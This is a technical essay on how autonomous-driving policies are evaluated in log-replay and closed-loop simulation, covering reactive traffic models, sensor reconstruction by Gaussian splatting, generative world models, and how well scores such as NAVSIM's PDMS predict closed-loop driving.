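The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and in the 2023 challenge collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other measure. A model that always predicts the same future does badly if the real driver did something else, so the score rewards a realistic spread of behaviour. The recording, submitted 32 times, scored only 0.722 because the score treats different moments of a run as independent samples. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, and a model in which everyone keeps their current speed and heading scored 0.287.

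Scores from different years aren't comparable. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a constant-velocity model at 0.3985 on the 2025 challenge, although that approach is no more realistic than it was in 2023. On the 2024 version, Hagedorn and colleagues report 0.62 for IDM and 0.76 for SMART. The two tied on motion (0.48), but SMART was ahead on interaction (0.80 against 0.72) and far ahead on road measures (0.86 against 0.56). According to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the same version with far fewer parameters than the learned models.

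A high realism score doesn't guarantee that traffic reacts sensibly to the ego, because the challenge compares simulations with what happened after the real ego's actions, and the entrant supplies both the simulated ego and the traffic. Montali and colleagues accept that it would be valuable to test the traffic against driving software the entrant doesn't control. *ReactSim-Bench* does roughly this, using 2,636 scenarios in which the ego departs from the log in speed, direction or sideways position. It checks whether the simulated traffic avoids the ego without crashing into others or leaving the road.

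Learned drivers can also cause crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725. Replacing recorded traffic with the more realistic model may therefore remove false collisions caused by cars that cannot react, but add others caused by the model's own driving.

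### Replacing only the road users that matter

Because every traffic model has faults, some developers keep most of the recording and model only the drivers whose reactions matter. *Collision Evaluation for Log-Based Simulations*, a Waymo patent (Nygaard, McCarthy and Stout, 2022), describes one way to do this. The simulator first runs the software among replayed traffic. If the tested car collides with another road user or comes very close, for example within 10 cm, the simulator starts a new run in which a responsive model replaces that road user. If the car then hits another road user, the simulator replaces that one too, up to a set number of replacements. A human reviewer sees the case only if the car still collides.

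The patent gives two reasons for not replacing all the recorded road users with models at the start. The tested software may perceive a modelled car perfectly, so the simulation can miss perception faults that the recorded data would have exposed. A model may also turn an aggressive driver into a polite one. Keeping the recorded traffic takes staff time, because someone must decide whether each failure comes from the software or from the simulation. Nygaard and colleagues expect their method to cut the number of these reviews dramatically, but give no figures.

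The procedure has the same bias as Waymo's analysis of disengagements, because it does not check a first run further if there was no collision. The patent's method partly corrects this by adding cars as well as replacing them. If the ego brakes hard or swerves on an empty stretch of road, the simulator can rerun the scene with a responsive car placed where the manoeuvre might have caused trouble.

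*How autonomous vehicle simulation works* instead recommends deciding in advance which road users could interact with the ego, replacing those, and replaying the rest. The essay considers this the best default for most tests. This method catches interactions that don't end in a collision, such as when a driver should have slowed down, but a car that seems irrelevant at the start may become relevant after 10 seconds of pose divergence.

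### When other drivers are too polite

Reactive traffic can hide the ego's mistakes. If every modelled driver brakes in time, the ego can pull out into a gap that is too small without a collision. Montali and colleagues call IDM drivers "overly accommodating". They also warn about methods that generate many simulated futures and then discard those with collisions, since the ego may have caused some of those collisions. Real roads have distracted drivers, so simulated traffic without them is easier to drive in.

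Hagedorn and colleagues tested how the choice of simulated traffic affects planner scores in nuPlan. They ran 13 planners in 1,090 scenarios of 15 seconds each, once among rule-based IDM cars and once among learned SMART cars. Twelve planners scored 2 to 8 points lower out of 100 with SMART, and the thirteenth scored the same. Learned planners lost the most points on collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort. The researchers attributed these losses to IDM cars leaving large gaps and yielding early. Scores for staying on the road and within the speed limit changed less.

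They also say that IDM traffic distorts the ranking of planners, but their standard scenarios give little support for this. Apart from ties, only two planners near the bottom changed places. The evidence is stronger in dense traffic where the tested car has to change lanes. The planner PlanTF had the highest score among IDM cars, 74 points, but fell to 42 among SMART cars, and two others fell from 61 to 0. A simple rule-based planner dropped only from 63 to 53, which was the highest score among SMART cars. These results come from just ten scenarios, so the exact scores mean little, but a drop from 61 to 0 is hard to explain by chance.

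IDM traffic can also be too harsh. Its cars don't respond to a tested car in the next lane, so a reasonable lane change may end in a collision that an attentive driver would have prevented. In several kinds of scenario with turns or lane changes, some planners scored higher with SMART traffic than with IDM. Replayed traffic can suit planners that learned from logs. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation scored 85 to 90 among replayed cars, the setting they had trained in, but had difficulty adapting to IDM traffic.

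Planner scores also depend on which learned traffic model is used. Hagedorn and colleagues and *nuPlan-R* both tested planners on nuPlan's set of hard scenarios, with IDM cars and with a learned model. Their IDM scores are nearly the same, so most of the difference between their scores with learned traffic comes from the learned models.

| Planner | IDM traffic (Hagedorn and colleagues) | SMART traffic | IDM traffic (*nuPlan-R*) | *nuPlan-R*'s learned traffic |
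|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by 16 points when SMART simulates the traffic, but PlanTF wins by 6 points with the other learned traffic model. Both traffic models aim to be realistic, yet a developer choosing between the planners would reach opposite conclusions depending on which traffic model they used.

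The top row doesn't settle the matter, because the recorded human follows a fixed path and can't react to simulated cars that behave differently from the recorded ones. This is Anguelov's problem in reverse. A human's real drive should score well in realistic traffic, but the score of 86 may mean only that the simulated cars stayed close to their recorded movements.

AETHER also measures how much the choice of traffic matters. Li and colleagues replaced the recorded vehicles in a scene with three IDM cars and counted the runs whose collision outcome changed. The outcome changed in 52% of UniAD's runs and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with about 5% and 6% when runs were repeated with identical settings. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the ego had fewer cars to hit, so the result mixes the effects of traffic density and behaviour. The researchers say that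 it "bounds rather than isolates" the effect of the traffic model. The result is good evidence that the traffic can decide whether a run ends in a collision, but it does little to show that polite driving is the reason.

Li and colleagues also did not test whether their main reactive traffic matches real driving. Its vehicles never change lanes, and they all brake by the same formula, regardless of who was driving in the recording. The 9 remaining not-at-fault collisions show that the modelled following vehicles usually stop in time, but real ones may not.

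Engineers can rely less on one model by varying it. *How autonomous vehicle simulation works* reproduces an experiment in which Waymo ran a scene many times, varying the reaction time of a tailgater behind the ego. A collision became unavoidable once the tailgater took longer than about 1 second to react. Comparing that limit with real drivers' reaction times is more informative than a pass or fail based on one assumed reaction time.

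## Sensor data once the car leaves its recorded path

A traffic model can place other cars sensibly around the simulated ego vehicle, but an end-to-end policy also needs camera images of those cars from positions the recording car never occupied.

### Why a recorded image fits only one position

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift in the image more than distant ones. For a move of $d$ metres, an object at distance $Z$ shifts by about $fd/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A camera with a 70° view and images 1,600 pixels wide has an $f$ of about 1,140. If the simulated car is 1 m left of its recorded position, a parked car 10 m ahead should appear 114 pixels further right, but a lorry 50 m ahead only 23. A uniform shift of the image can't produce both, and the recording has no pixels for the strip of road that the parked car hid. A change of heading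 is easier to correct, because it shifts everything by roughly the same amount (about 40 pixels for 2°) whatever its distance.

Lidar points have 3D coordinates, so a simulator can recalculate their positions relative to the new viewpoint. The points still cover only the surfaces that the beams reached from the old position. For example, the area that a van hid from the recorded car stays empty, even if the simulated car would have a clear view of it.

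Object-level replay avoids most of this, but it keeps the errors the detector made from the recorded position. If the detector missed a cyclist 60 m away, the cyclist is absent from the object list even when the simulated car is much closer.

An end-to-end policy takes camera images as input instead of an object list, so replaying the recorded images unaltered would hide the errors that closed-loop replay is supposed to expose. If the policy drifted 1 m to the left, it would still receive images recorded from the middle of the lane, which would not show that it needed to correct its position.

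### Rebuilding a log as a 3D scene

One solution is to turn the log into a 3D model of the street and render the model from the new position. The usual technique is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a size and orientation, a colour and an opacity. For each pixel, the renderer goes through the Gaussians along the line of sight from front to back and blends their colours $c_i$ according to their opacities $\alpha_i$:

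$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

If the front Gaussian has an opacity of 0.6 and the one behind it has an opacity of 0.5, the front one supplies 60% of the colour and the one behind it supplies 20% (0.5 × 0.4).

A program usually starts by placing Gaussians at the lidar points. It then renders the scene from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. Li and colleagues run 30,000 rounds of this on each nuScenes log for their simulator AETHER.

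NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, written with the carmaker Li Auto, describes how companies do this in production. The software keeps separate sets of Gaussians for the background, the road surface, moving vehicles and pedestrians, and a separate image for the sky. Because each vehicle has its own Gaussians, the simulator can draw it wherever a traffic model places it. The separation depends on accurate boxes around every moving object, and errors in the boxes or in the recorded car's position cause blurred or doubled images. Traffic lights need colours that change over time, or they stay in one state or blur between two. If the simulated car is slower than the recorded one, it may still be driving when the log ends. In that case, NVIDIA recommends holding the static scene at a valid moment and supplying the positions of moving objects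 explicitly.

The same Gaussians can produce lidar data. Li and colleagues tested this on another dataset, PandaSet, using recorded lidar sweeps that they had left out of the fitting. The median squared distance error was 0.0066 m², which corresponds to an error of about 8 cm for a typical beam. The root-mean-square error was 2.85 m, so some beams were wrong by many metres. These sweeps all came from the recorded path, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of the simulated lidar away from it.

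Reconstruction is getting much faster. NVIDIA's standard software averages about 18 minutes per six-camera scene on one graphics card. *Instant NuRec*, a neural network that predicts the Gaussians directly, takes about 1.5 seconds to reconstruct a log of 10 to 20 seconds.

### Repairing views from off the path

The scene is fitted only to images from the recorded path, and many wrong arrangements of Gaussians look right from there. A piece of kerb could float above the road and line up with the real kerb in every recorded image, but appear in the wrong place from 3 m to the side. NVIDIA's software reduces such errors by keeping the road's Gaussians close to a flat surface. Li Auto also projects lidar points and camera images into shifted positions and uses the results as extra training views.

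Many simulators then repair the rendered images with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates images. Li and colleagues trained theirs on 2,400 pairs of damaged and real images. They had no real photographs from off the path, so they made the damaged images by stopping the fitting early and rendering from recorded positions. The model therefore learned to repair damage that is similar, but not identical, to the damage in off-path images.

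A repair model could also move or invent objects. Li and colleagues found that repair moved road users in the images by a median of 0.05 pixels. This test covered only road users that an independent detector had found before the repair, so it couldn't reveal invented ones. The detector found 13,185 road users in the repaired images, up from 11,436. At least some of the additional ones were probably real, because the driving policies' own detection scores, which count only objects known to be in the scene, also rose.

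NVIDIA reports that its repair model, Harmonizer, makes images look clearly better but usually lowers their measured quality and the scores of software that uses them. One possible reason is that the cameras differ from those in the model's training data, and NVIDIA recommends retraining the model on at least 3,000 image pairs from the new cameras.

Whether a simulator repairs its images can change a test's result. In AETHER, the policy VAD completed 42% of its route with repair and 10% without. Leaving out the repair changed the collision outcome in 10% of UniAD's runs and 15% of TransFuser's, 2 to 2.5 times the rate at which outcomes differed between identical runs. Repair is also the slowest part of the simulation, taking 0.93 of the 1.97 seconds AETHER needs to compute a quarter of a second of driving with UniAD.

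### Generating the view instead

A generative world model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that produces the next images from the previous ones and the car's movements, so it doesn't need a 3D model of the street. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3, that produces both camera and lidar data. It can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo says that Gaussian splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one, whereas its own model stays realistic. The announcement supports this with example scenes but no measurements.

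*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how such a model works inside a simulator. The model starts from one real image and a text description of the weather and lighting. At each step, the simulator sends it a simple drawing of the lane lines and boxes for the other road users, as they would appear from the ego's new position, and the model turns the drawing into realistic images. The model also keeps a memory of earlier frames so the scene stays consistent.

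The single-camera version generates 8 frames at a time (0.27 seconds of driving at 30 frames per second), and the four-camera version generates 16 (0.53 seconds). The simulator has to fix every car's movement for that period in advance, so the ego follows its last plan until the next batch and reacts late to anything new.

Generated images get less realistic as a run goes on. NVIDIA's researchers measured this with the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. It rose from 95.5 in the first 5 seconds to 268.4 in the last 5 seconds of a 20-second run. Images from reconstructed scenes instead get worse as the car moves farther from the recorded path.

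The more serious problem for replay is that a generative model fills gaps with whatever is plausible. If the log has no images of a side street, the model has to make them up, perhaps with a van parked there. A policy that stops for the van may have behaved well, but the run no longer shows what would have happened on the recorded drive. Li and colleagues make the related objection that generated scenes without an explicit 3D structure can be inconsistent from one moment to the next.

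An invented object may also have no box in the simulator, so a collision check that compares boxes would miss a collision between the ego and that object. OmniDreams includes a variant trained to animate objects without boxes, so that users can add an unusual animal or obstacle to the first image. In that variant, the model determines how the object moves, not the simulator.

Waymo's model can convert dashcam videos into simulations, which Waymo says have the "highest degree of realism and factuality" because they come from actual footage. A generated scene is well suited to testing how software responds to an elephant. A reconstruction of the drive is better evidence of whether a safety driver's takeover was necessary, as long as the simulated car stays near the recorded path. The two methods can also be combined, as when NVIDIA's researchers retrained OmniDreams to repair images from reconstructed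 scenes.

### What a policy detects in rendered images

An image can look convincing to a person and still cause errors in a driving policy, so Li and colleagues also measured what the policies detected. They rendered 17 nuScenes scenes from the recorded path and from up to 3 m to the side, then ran the object detectors built into UniAD and VAD on the rendered images. The detection score is the mean of the average precision for vehicles and for pedestrians. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of rendered and real images, and a lower value means a closer match.

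| Images | FID | UniAD, overall | UniAD, vehicles | UniAD, pedestrians | VAD, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded path | – | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.345 | 0.202 |
| Rendered, recorded path | 16.9 | 0.265 | 0.392 | 0.137 | 0.170 |
| Rendered, 3 m to the side | 25.5 | 0.242 | 0.370 | 0.114 | 0.149 |

Replacing real images with rendered ones lowers UniAD's overall score by 30% even on the recorded path, and moving 3 m to the side lowers it by only another 9%. The six other methods in the comparison did worse, with FIDs between 37 and 136 on the recorded path.

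UniAD detects vehicles almost as well in rendered images as in real ones, but its detection score for pedestrians falls by 60%. A simulated collision with a pedestrian is therefore weaker evidence against UniAD than one with a car. Pedestrians are small and change shape as they walk, which probably makes them harder to reconstruct.

Rendering also changes the plans. On the recorded path, the average distance between plans made from rendered images and plans made from real images was 0.41 m for UniAD and 0.38 m for VAD.

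### The trusted radius

Li and colleagues use these detection scores to decide how far the car can stray before a result becomes doubtful. For each sideways distance $\delta$ from the recorded path, they calculate how much of the policy's average precision (AP) remains:

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{\text{AP at distance } \delta}{\text{AP on the recorded path}}$$

The trusted radius is the largest distance up to which $\rho$ stays at 0.9 or higher. UniAD kept at least 94% of its score past 3 m, so its radius is 3 m. VAD kept 96% at 2 m but 88% at 3 m, so its radius is 2 m. AETHER marks a step as trusted if the car is within this radius and its heading is within 10° of the recorded route.

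Both scores in the ratio $\rho$ come from rendered images. If the denominator were UniAD's score on real images, $\rho$ would be 0.70 even on the recorded path, and no step would count as trusted. "Trusted" therefore means about as good as AETHER's images on the recorded path, which is a lower standard than matching real images.

Li and colleagues tested four policies, and 78% of steps were trusted. Heading was the main reason steps were not trusted. Of all steps, 13.5% broke only the heading limit and 2.0% broke only the sideways limit. Of the 139 at-fault collisions in reactive traffic, 64% happened in a trusted step. By policy, the share was 79% for TransFuser, 76% for UniAD, 59% for GaussianFusion and 51% for VAD.

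The other 36% of collisions happened in the 22% of steps that were not trusted, so collisions were more common there. Poor images may be one reason, but a car that is far off its recorded path or pointing the wrong way is more likely to crash even with perfect images. Lowering the heading limit from 10° to 5° reduces the share of VAD's at-fault collisions that happen in trusted steps from 51% to 35%.

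The limits of the flag are clearest when UniAD starts a run away from the recorded path. Its driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.515 from the recorded position, 0.432 from 1 m to the side, 0.289 from 2 m and 0.253 from 3 m. Detection hardly changed over those distances. Li and colleagues conclude that lost detection does not explain the drop, but that other outputs, such as UniAD's map of the lanes, may have got worse. UniAD may also be bad at recovering from a position almost a full lane away, which would be a genuine fault in the policy. Repeating the runs with a planner that receives exact object positions would show how much harder the offset starts are in themselves.

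### Evidence from AlpaSim

AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source simulator for end-to-end policies. According to NVIDIA, separate programs handle the policy, rendering, traffic, controller and physics, so a researcher can replace any one of them. It came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports that AlpaSim uses a separate ground surface and map to check whether the car collides or leaves the road, so poor images don't affect these checks directly.

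The best evidence that such simulations resemble reality comes from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared real drives with simulations of the same scenes, using the same driving policy in both. NVIDIA says the simulations ran in AlpaSim. Across 138 events at junctions and 75 on bends, the correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

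These correlations are high, but they are weak evidence about images from far off the path, because a policy that drives a scene in simulation much as it did on the road stays close to the recorded positions. The distance to the nearest vehicle also depends heavily on the scene, since a crowded junction gives small distances both in simulation and on the road. Luo and colleagues estimated average performance, not the frequency of rare failures.

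The openpilot study *Lao Siji* (November 2026) tested how much training in the simulator matters. It ran seven policies on 433 AlpaSim scenes with replayed traffic. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed 4 m or more from its route, and otherwise scored up to 1 for progress. The study also tested the policies on HUGSIM, another simulator that uses Gaussian splatting, in which none of them had trained.

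| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim scenes | AlpaSim score | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | 0.119 | 0.327 |
| AutoVLA | no | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| WA-JEPA | no | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| DrivoR | no | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| openpilot, as shipped | no | 0.377 | 0.182 |
| garage | yes | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji (openpilot with further training) | yes | 0.907 | 0.460 |

Every policy that had not trained in AlpaSim scored zero in at least half of the scenes. The researchers conclude that these scores measure "the domain gap as much as the planner", meaning the difference between the simulator and the policies' training data. Results from HUGSIM support this conclusion, because WA-JEPA does as well there as the two policies that trained in AlpaSim but falls far behind them in AlpaSim.

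Openpilot's results suggest that strange-looking images are only part of the gap. The shipped model can't turn at junctions, which explains many of its failures. Further training on human driving logs, before the model had driven in the simulator, raised its score from 0.377 to 0.766. The researchers never changed the part of the model that interprets images, so the improvement did not come from a better vision system, though the later layers may have adapted to how rendered images look.

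### Planner fault or rendering fault

The openpilot study also found failures that came from how the simulator's controller carried out the policy's plans, rather than from the policy's decisions or the images. When the researchers passed Lao Siji's plans straight to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes, which would look like a policy failure to anyone who saw only the scores. The plans sometimes required more braking than the brakes could deliver, and the controller compensated by steering. After a layer of rules converted the plans into speeds the car could reach, the car did not spin in any run.

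AETHER's flag helps engineers identify which collisions to treat with suspicion. It can't settle an individual case, because the trusted radius is an average over many frames, and the object that mattered may have been blurred in any one of them. Li and colleagues say that the flag doesn't certify fidelity to the real world or cover maps or motion forecasts. Two of their four policies have no detector they could read, so they used UniAD's radius for both.

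Li Auto uses checks that don't depend on a radius. Before it adopts a new reconstruction, it reruns the closed-loop simulation and compares the simulated path with the recorded one. A large difference suggests that the reconstruction has changed the policy's behaviour. Li Auto also lets the car follow the recorded path, or one very close to it, up to a chosen moment, then hands control to the software. The images are then at their best when the software makes its first decisions, but the run provides little evidence about what the software does after the car has moved far from the recorded path.

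For a single collision, the policy's detections are often the most useful evidence of whether the rendering caused it. In one AETHER run at night, UniAD entered a junction without stopping for a bus coming from the right and hit it after 4.25 seconds. If UniAD detected the bus, its planner had the information it needed, and the rendering is an unlikely cause. If UniAD missed the bus, an engineer can run it on the real image recorded closest to that point. If it detects the bus there, the rendering is the most likely cause.

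## Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop replay with rendered images is slow. One 12-second run of UniAD in AETHER takes more than a minute and a half. Comparing a plan with a log takes almost no time, but ranking nuPlan's planners by displacement error nearly reversed their closed-loop order. Researchers have since designed scores that use recorded camera images, as open-loop replay does, but rate a plan by what would happen if the car followed it.

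### One plan, carried out for four seconds

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark of this kind, built on nuPlan's logs. The policy receives sensor data from a chosen moment and up to 1.5 seconds before it, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. It returns a plan for the next 4 seconds and receives no further input. The benchmark then simulates the plan among replayed traffic, updating the ego's position ten times a second with the same kind of controller and bicycle model as nuPlan.

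The result is the PDM Score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, the basis of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which rates its own options in the same way:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the ego leaves the drivable area. EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of the distance PDM-Closed could safely have covered. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the ego, holding its speed and heading, would at any moment be less than a second from hitting something. C (comfort) is 0 if the acceleration or jerk exceeds a limit.

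A plan that hits nothing, stays on the road and covers 60% of the possible distance scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.83. A plan that puts a wheel off the road scores 0, however good the rest is. A planner that stays stopped at a green light, like the copycat model that repeats the driver's last action, scores 7/12, or 0.58. This is much worse than its rating under displacement error, but still high for a car that never moves.

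The researchers also removed scenes where a rule that keeps the current speed and heading did well, and scenes where the human driver did badly. This lowered the rule's score from 79 to 22 out of 100 and raised the human's from 91 to 95. A planner that ignores the cameras therefore can't do well on the remaining scenes just by driving straight on.

A four-second rollout avoids some of the false collisions that replayed traffic causes. In the earlier braking example, the replayed follower would hit the ego at 4.3 seconds, after the rollout has ended. But the rollout also ends before the policy has to deal with the consequences of its plan. For example, the score does not penalise a plan that ends with the car just inside the kerb and pointing towards it.

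Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, class this first version of NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, because the policy plans once and gets no feedback. This is the better label, even though the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path, which is why the score can include progress.

*NAVSIM* tested how well PDMS predicts closed-loop driving by running planners through nuPlan's closed-loop simulator on 396 scenarios. PDMS agreed with the closed-loop scores much better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. Some of that agreement arises because PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and rewards the same things. nuPlan also gives its planners exact object positions, so the comparison tests the scoring rule and the short rollout but not the camera images.

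### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to test whether a policy can recover from its own first plan. They rendered the images for this stage before testing any policy.

The first stage is a 4-second rollout like NAVSIM's, except that other vehicles react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. For the second stage, the researchers choose start points around the human driver's position after those 4 seconds. They space the points 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m to each side, and 5 m apart along the road, over the range a car could reach by braking or accelerating at 4 m/s². They give each point a heading and past motion from a similar human drive, and discard points that already break a rule, such as those off the road. They then render the camera views from the remaining points by Gaussian splatting.

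The policy plans from every one of these points, and each plan gets its own score $s_2^i$. The points close to where the policy's first plan ended count most:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i = \frac{w^i}{\sum_k w^k}, \qquad w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $x^i$ is a start point, $\hat x$ is where the first plan ended, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. If distances are in metres and the plan ends 10 cm to the left of a start point, that point gets about 60% of the weight, its left neighbour 28% and its right neighbour 10%. Points 5 m further along the road get almost none.

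The grid's start points are so far apart along the direction of travel that a plan can end 2.5 m from the nearest one. Because the weights always add up to 1, the score then measures recovery from a place the car would not have been. Still, unlike a single rollout, the method tests how a policy plans after its own error. If its first plan drifts 1 m to the left, it has to plan again from about 1 m to the left, with images that match that position.

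The scoring rule extends PDMS with penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and with smaller terms for lane keeping and comfort. It ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for briefly crossing the centre line to pass an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues accept that it could hide real failures.

The two-stage method was tested on 83 planners, using 244 recorded starting moments and 4,164 shifted ones, and its scores were compared with those from 8-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan. The R², the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 0.8 for the two-stage score and 0.7 for a single rollout. Displacement error had almost no relation to the closed-loop scores. Extending the single rollout from 4 to 8 seconds did not close the gap, so the improvement came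 from making the policy plan again from a new position. The method needs about 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 for a closed-loop run.

The correlation of 0.8 probably somewhat overstates how well the method predicts closed-loop driving. The 83 planners are variants of only five designs, and some of them simply hold a constant speed or acceleration. Including planners that would fail any test widens the spread of scores, which raises the correlation. Cao and colleagues also used the correlation with nuPlan to choose how to weight and combine the scores, so they partly fitted the method to the result it is supposed to predict.

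More importantly for end-to-end policies, the nuPlan planners again worked from exact object positions, so the 0.8 does not depend on the rendered images. Cao and colleagues checked the images separately with LTF, a camera-only planner trained on real images. At the recorded position, its planning score was 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with rendered ones. The score was only 44.2 when LTF started from the shifted points, although its perception of the rendered scenes was almost as good there as at the recorded position. They conclude that LTF plans poorly from unfamiliar positions.

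Some of that drop must come from harder start points. The score for staying in the drivable area fell from 98.8 in the first stage to 90.6 in the second for PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions and needs no images. LTF's score fell by about the same amount, from 79.5 to 70.2.

### Eight methods on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues asked whether NAVSIM scores predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with a dangerous situation and traffic that reacts. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. They ran no tests themselves but collected published results, and found eight methods with a full set of scores on both benchmarks.

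| Method | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

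The overall NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress correlated most strongly with the Bench2Drive result (0.83), followed by staying on the drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and collisions (0.45). In a separate set of seven methods, the correlation for displacement error was only −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger error should mean worse driving, but with so few methods this one is indistinguishable from zero.

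The sample is also small, at eight methods. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98 for the progress correlation of 0.90, and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation of 0.45, so the data can't establish that progress is a better predictor than collisions. The collision scores of all eight methods lie between 97.8 and 99.5, a narrow range for ranking them. Much of the weak collision result is due to SafeDrive, and the correlation rises to about 0.67 without it.

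SafeDrive has the best collision score in the table but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive driving too cautiously and Bench2Drive penalising slow driving. Their own data fit this poorly, since Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 both beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive with lower progress scores. The Bench2Drive results in the table also follow a protocol that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so slowness should have lowered SafeDrive's score only slightly. The cause is unknown and may be partly chance, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

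The rank correlation of 0.90 also depends on which methods the table includes. Yang and colleagues list three more with results on both benchmarks. EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM and 65.0 on Bench2Drive, DriveDPO 90.0 and 62.0, and AutoVLA 89.1 and 78.8. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.7 and 65.0 for its policy. Adding these four to the eight lowers the correlation to 0.57. Wang and colleagues left out methods that used a different configuration on each benchmark, and that rule might exclude some of the four. Even so, a developer can't count on two NAVSIM scores in the low nineties to show which policy drives better in CARLA.

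NAVSIM and Bench2Drive also differ in more than whether the loop is closed, which makes their scores hard to compare. NAVSIM uses real camera images, while Bench2Drive uses images from CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. Researchers usually train a method separately for each benchmark, as Guo and colleagues did with iPad, so the two scores come from different learned parameters. The traffic, the roads and the way the car follows its plan differ as well. If a method does well on NAVSIM and badly on Bench2Drive, closing the loop may have exposed a weakness, or the method may simply have learned less from CARLA's images. Agreement between the benchmarks is more informative than disagreement, because it holds despite all these differences.

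### Twenty versions of one policy

Guo and colleagues avoided the change of images by running both tests in Bench2Drive. They took 20 versions of iPad saved after the tenth round of training, by which point its performance had settled. They scored each version's 3-second plans among replayed traffic, then let each version drive in closed loop.

The overall replay score and the progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision and time-to-collision scores fell as it improved, so versions that looked safer in replay tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suspect this is because replayed traffic cannot react, while the other cars in CARLA can. The comfort score also fell as closed-loop performance improved, probably because many Bench2Drive situations require sudden braking.

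The replayed-traffic explanation is plausible and matches AETHER's finding that replay adds collisions, though the ego vehicle was not at fault in most of them. Noise could also explain the result. Versions saved this late in training differ little, and Bench2Drive sets aside only 50 recorded clips for open-loop scoring, so a few collisions could determine the sign of the correlation.

### When policies train on the score

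Any score predicts less well once developers optimise for it. Yang and colleagues describe policies that use the NAVSIM score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy tries out plans and learns to prefer those with high rewards. iPad learns to predict the same score for each of its 64 candidate plans and picks the plan with the highest predicted score.

By 2026, many policies had similar scores. Yang and colleagues list more than a dozen between 89 and 92, and warn that such small differences are hard to interpret. EvaDrive scored 94.9, almost the same as the human driver's 95, but finished only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes without an infraction.

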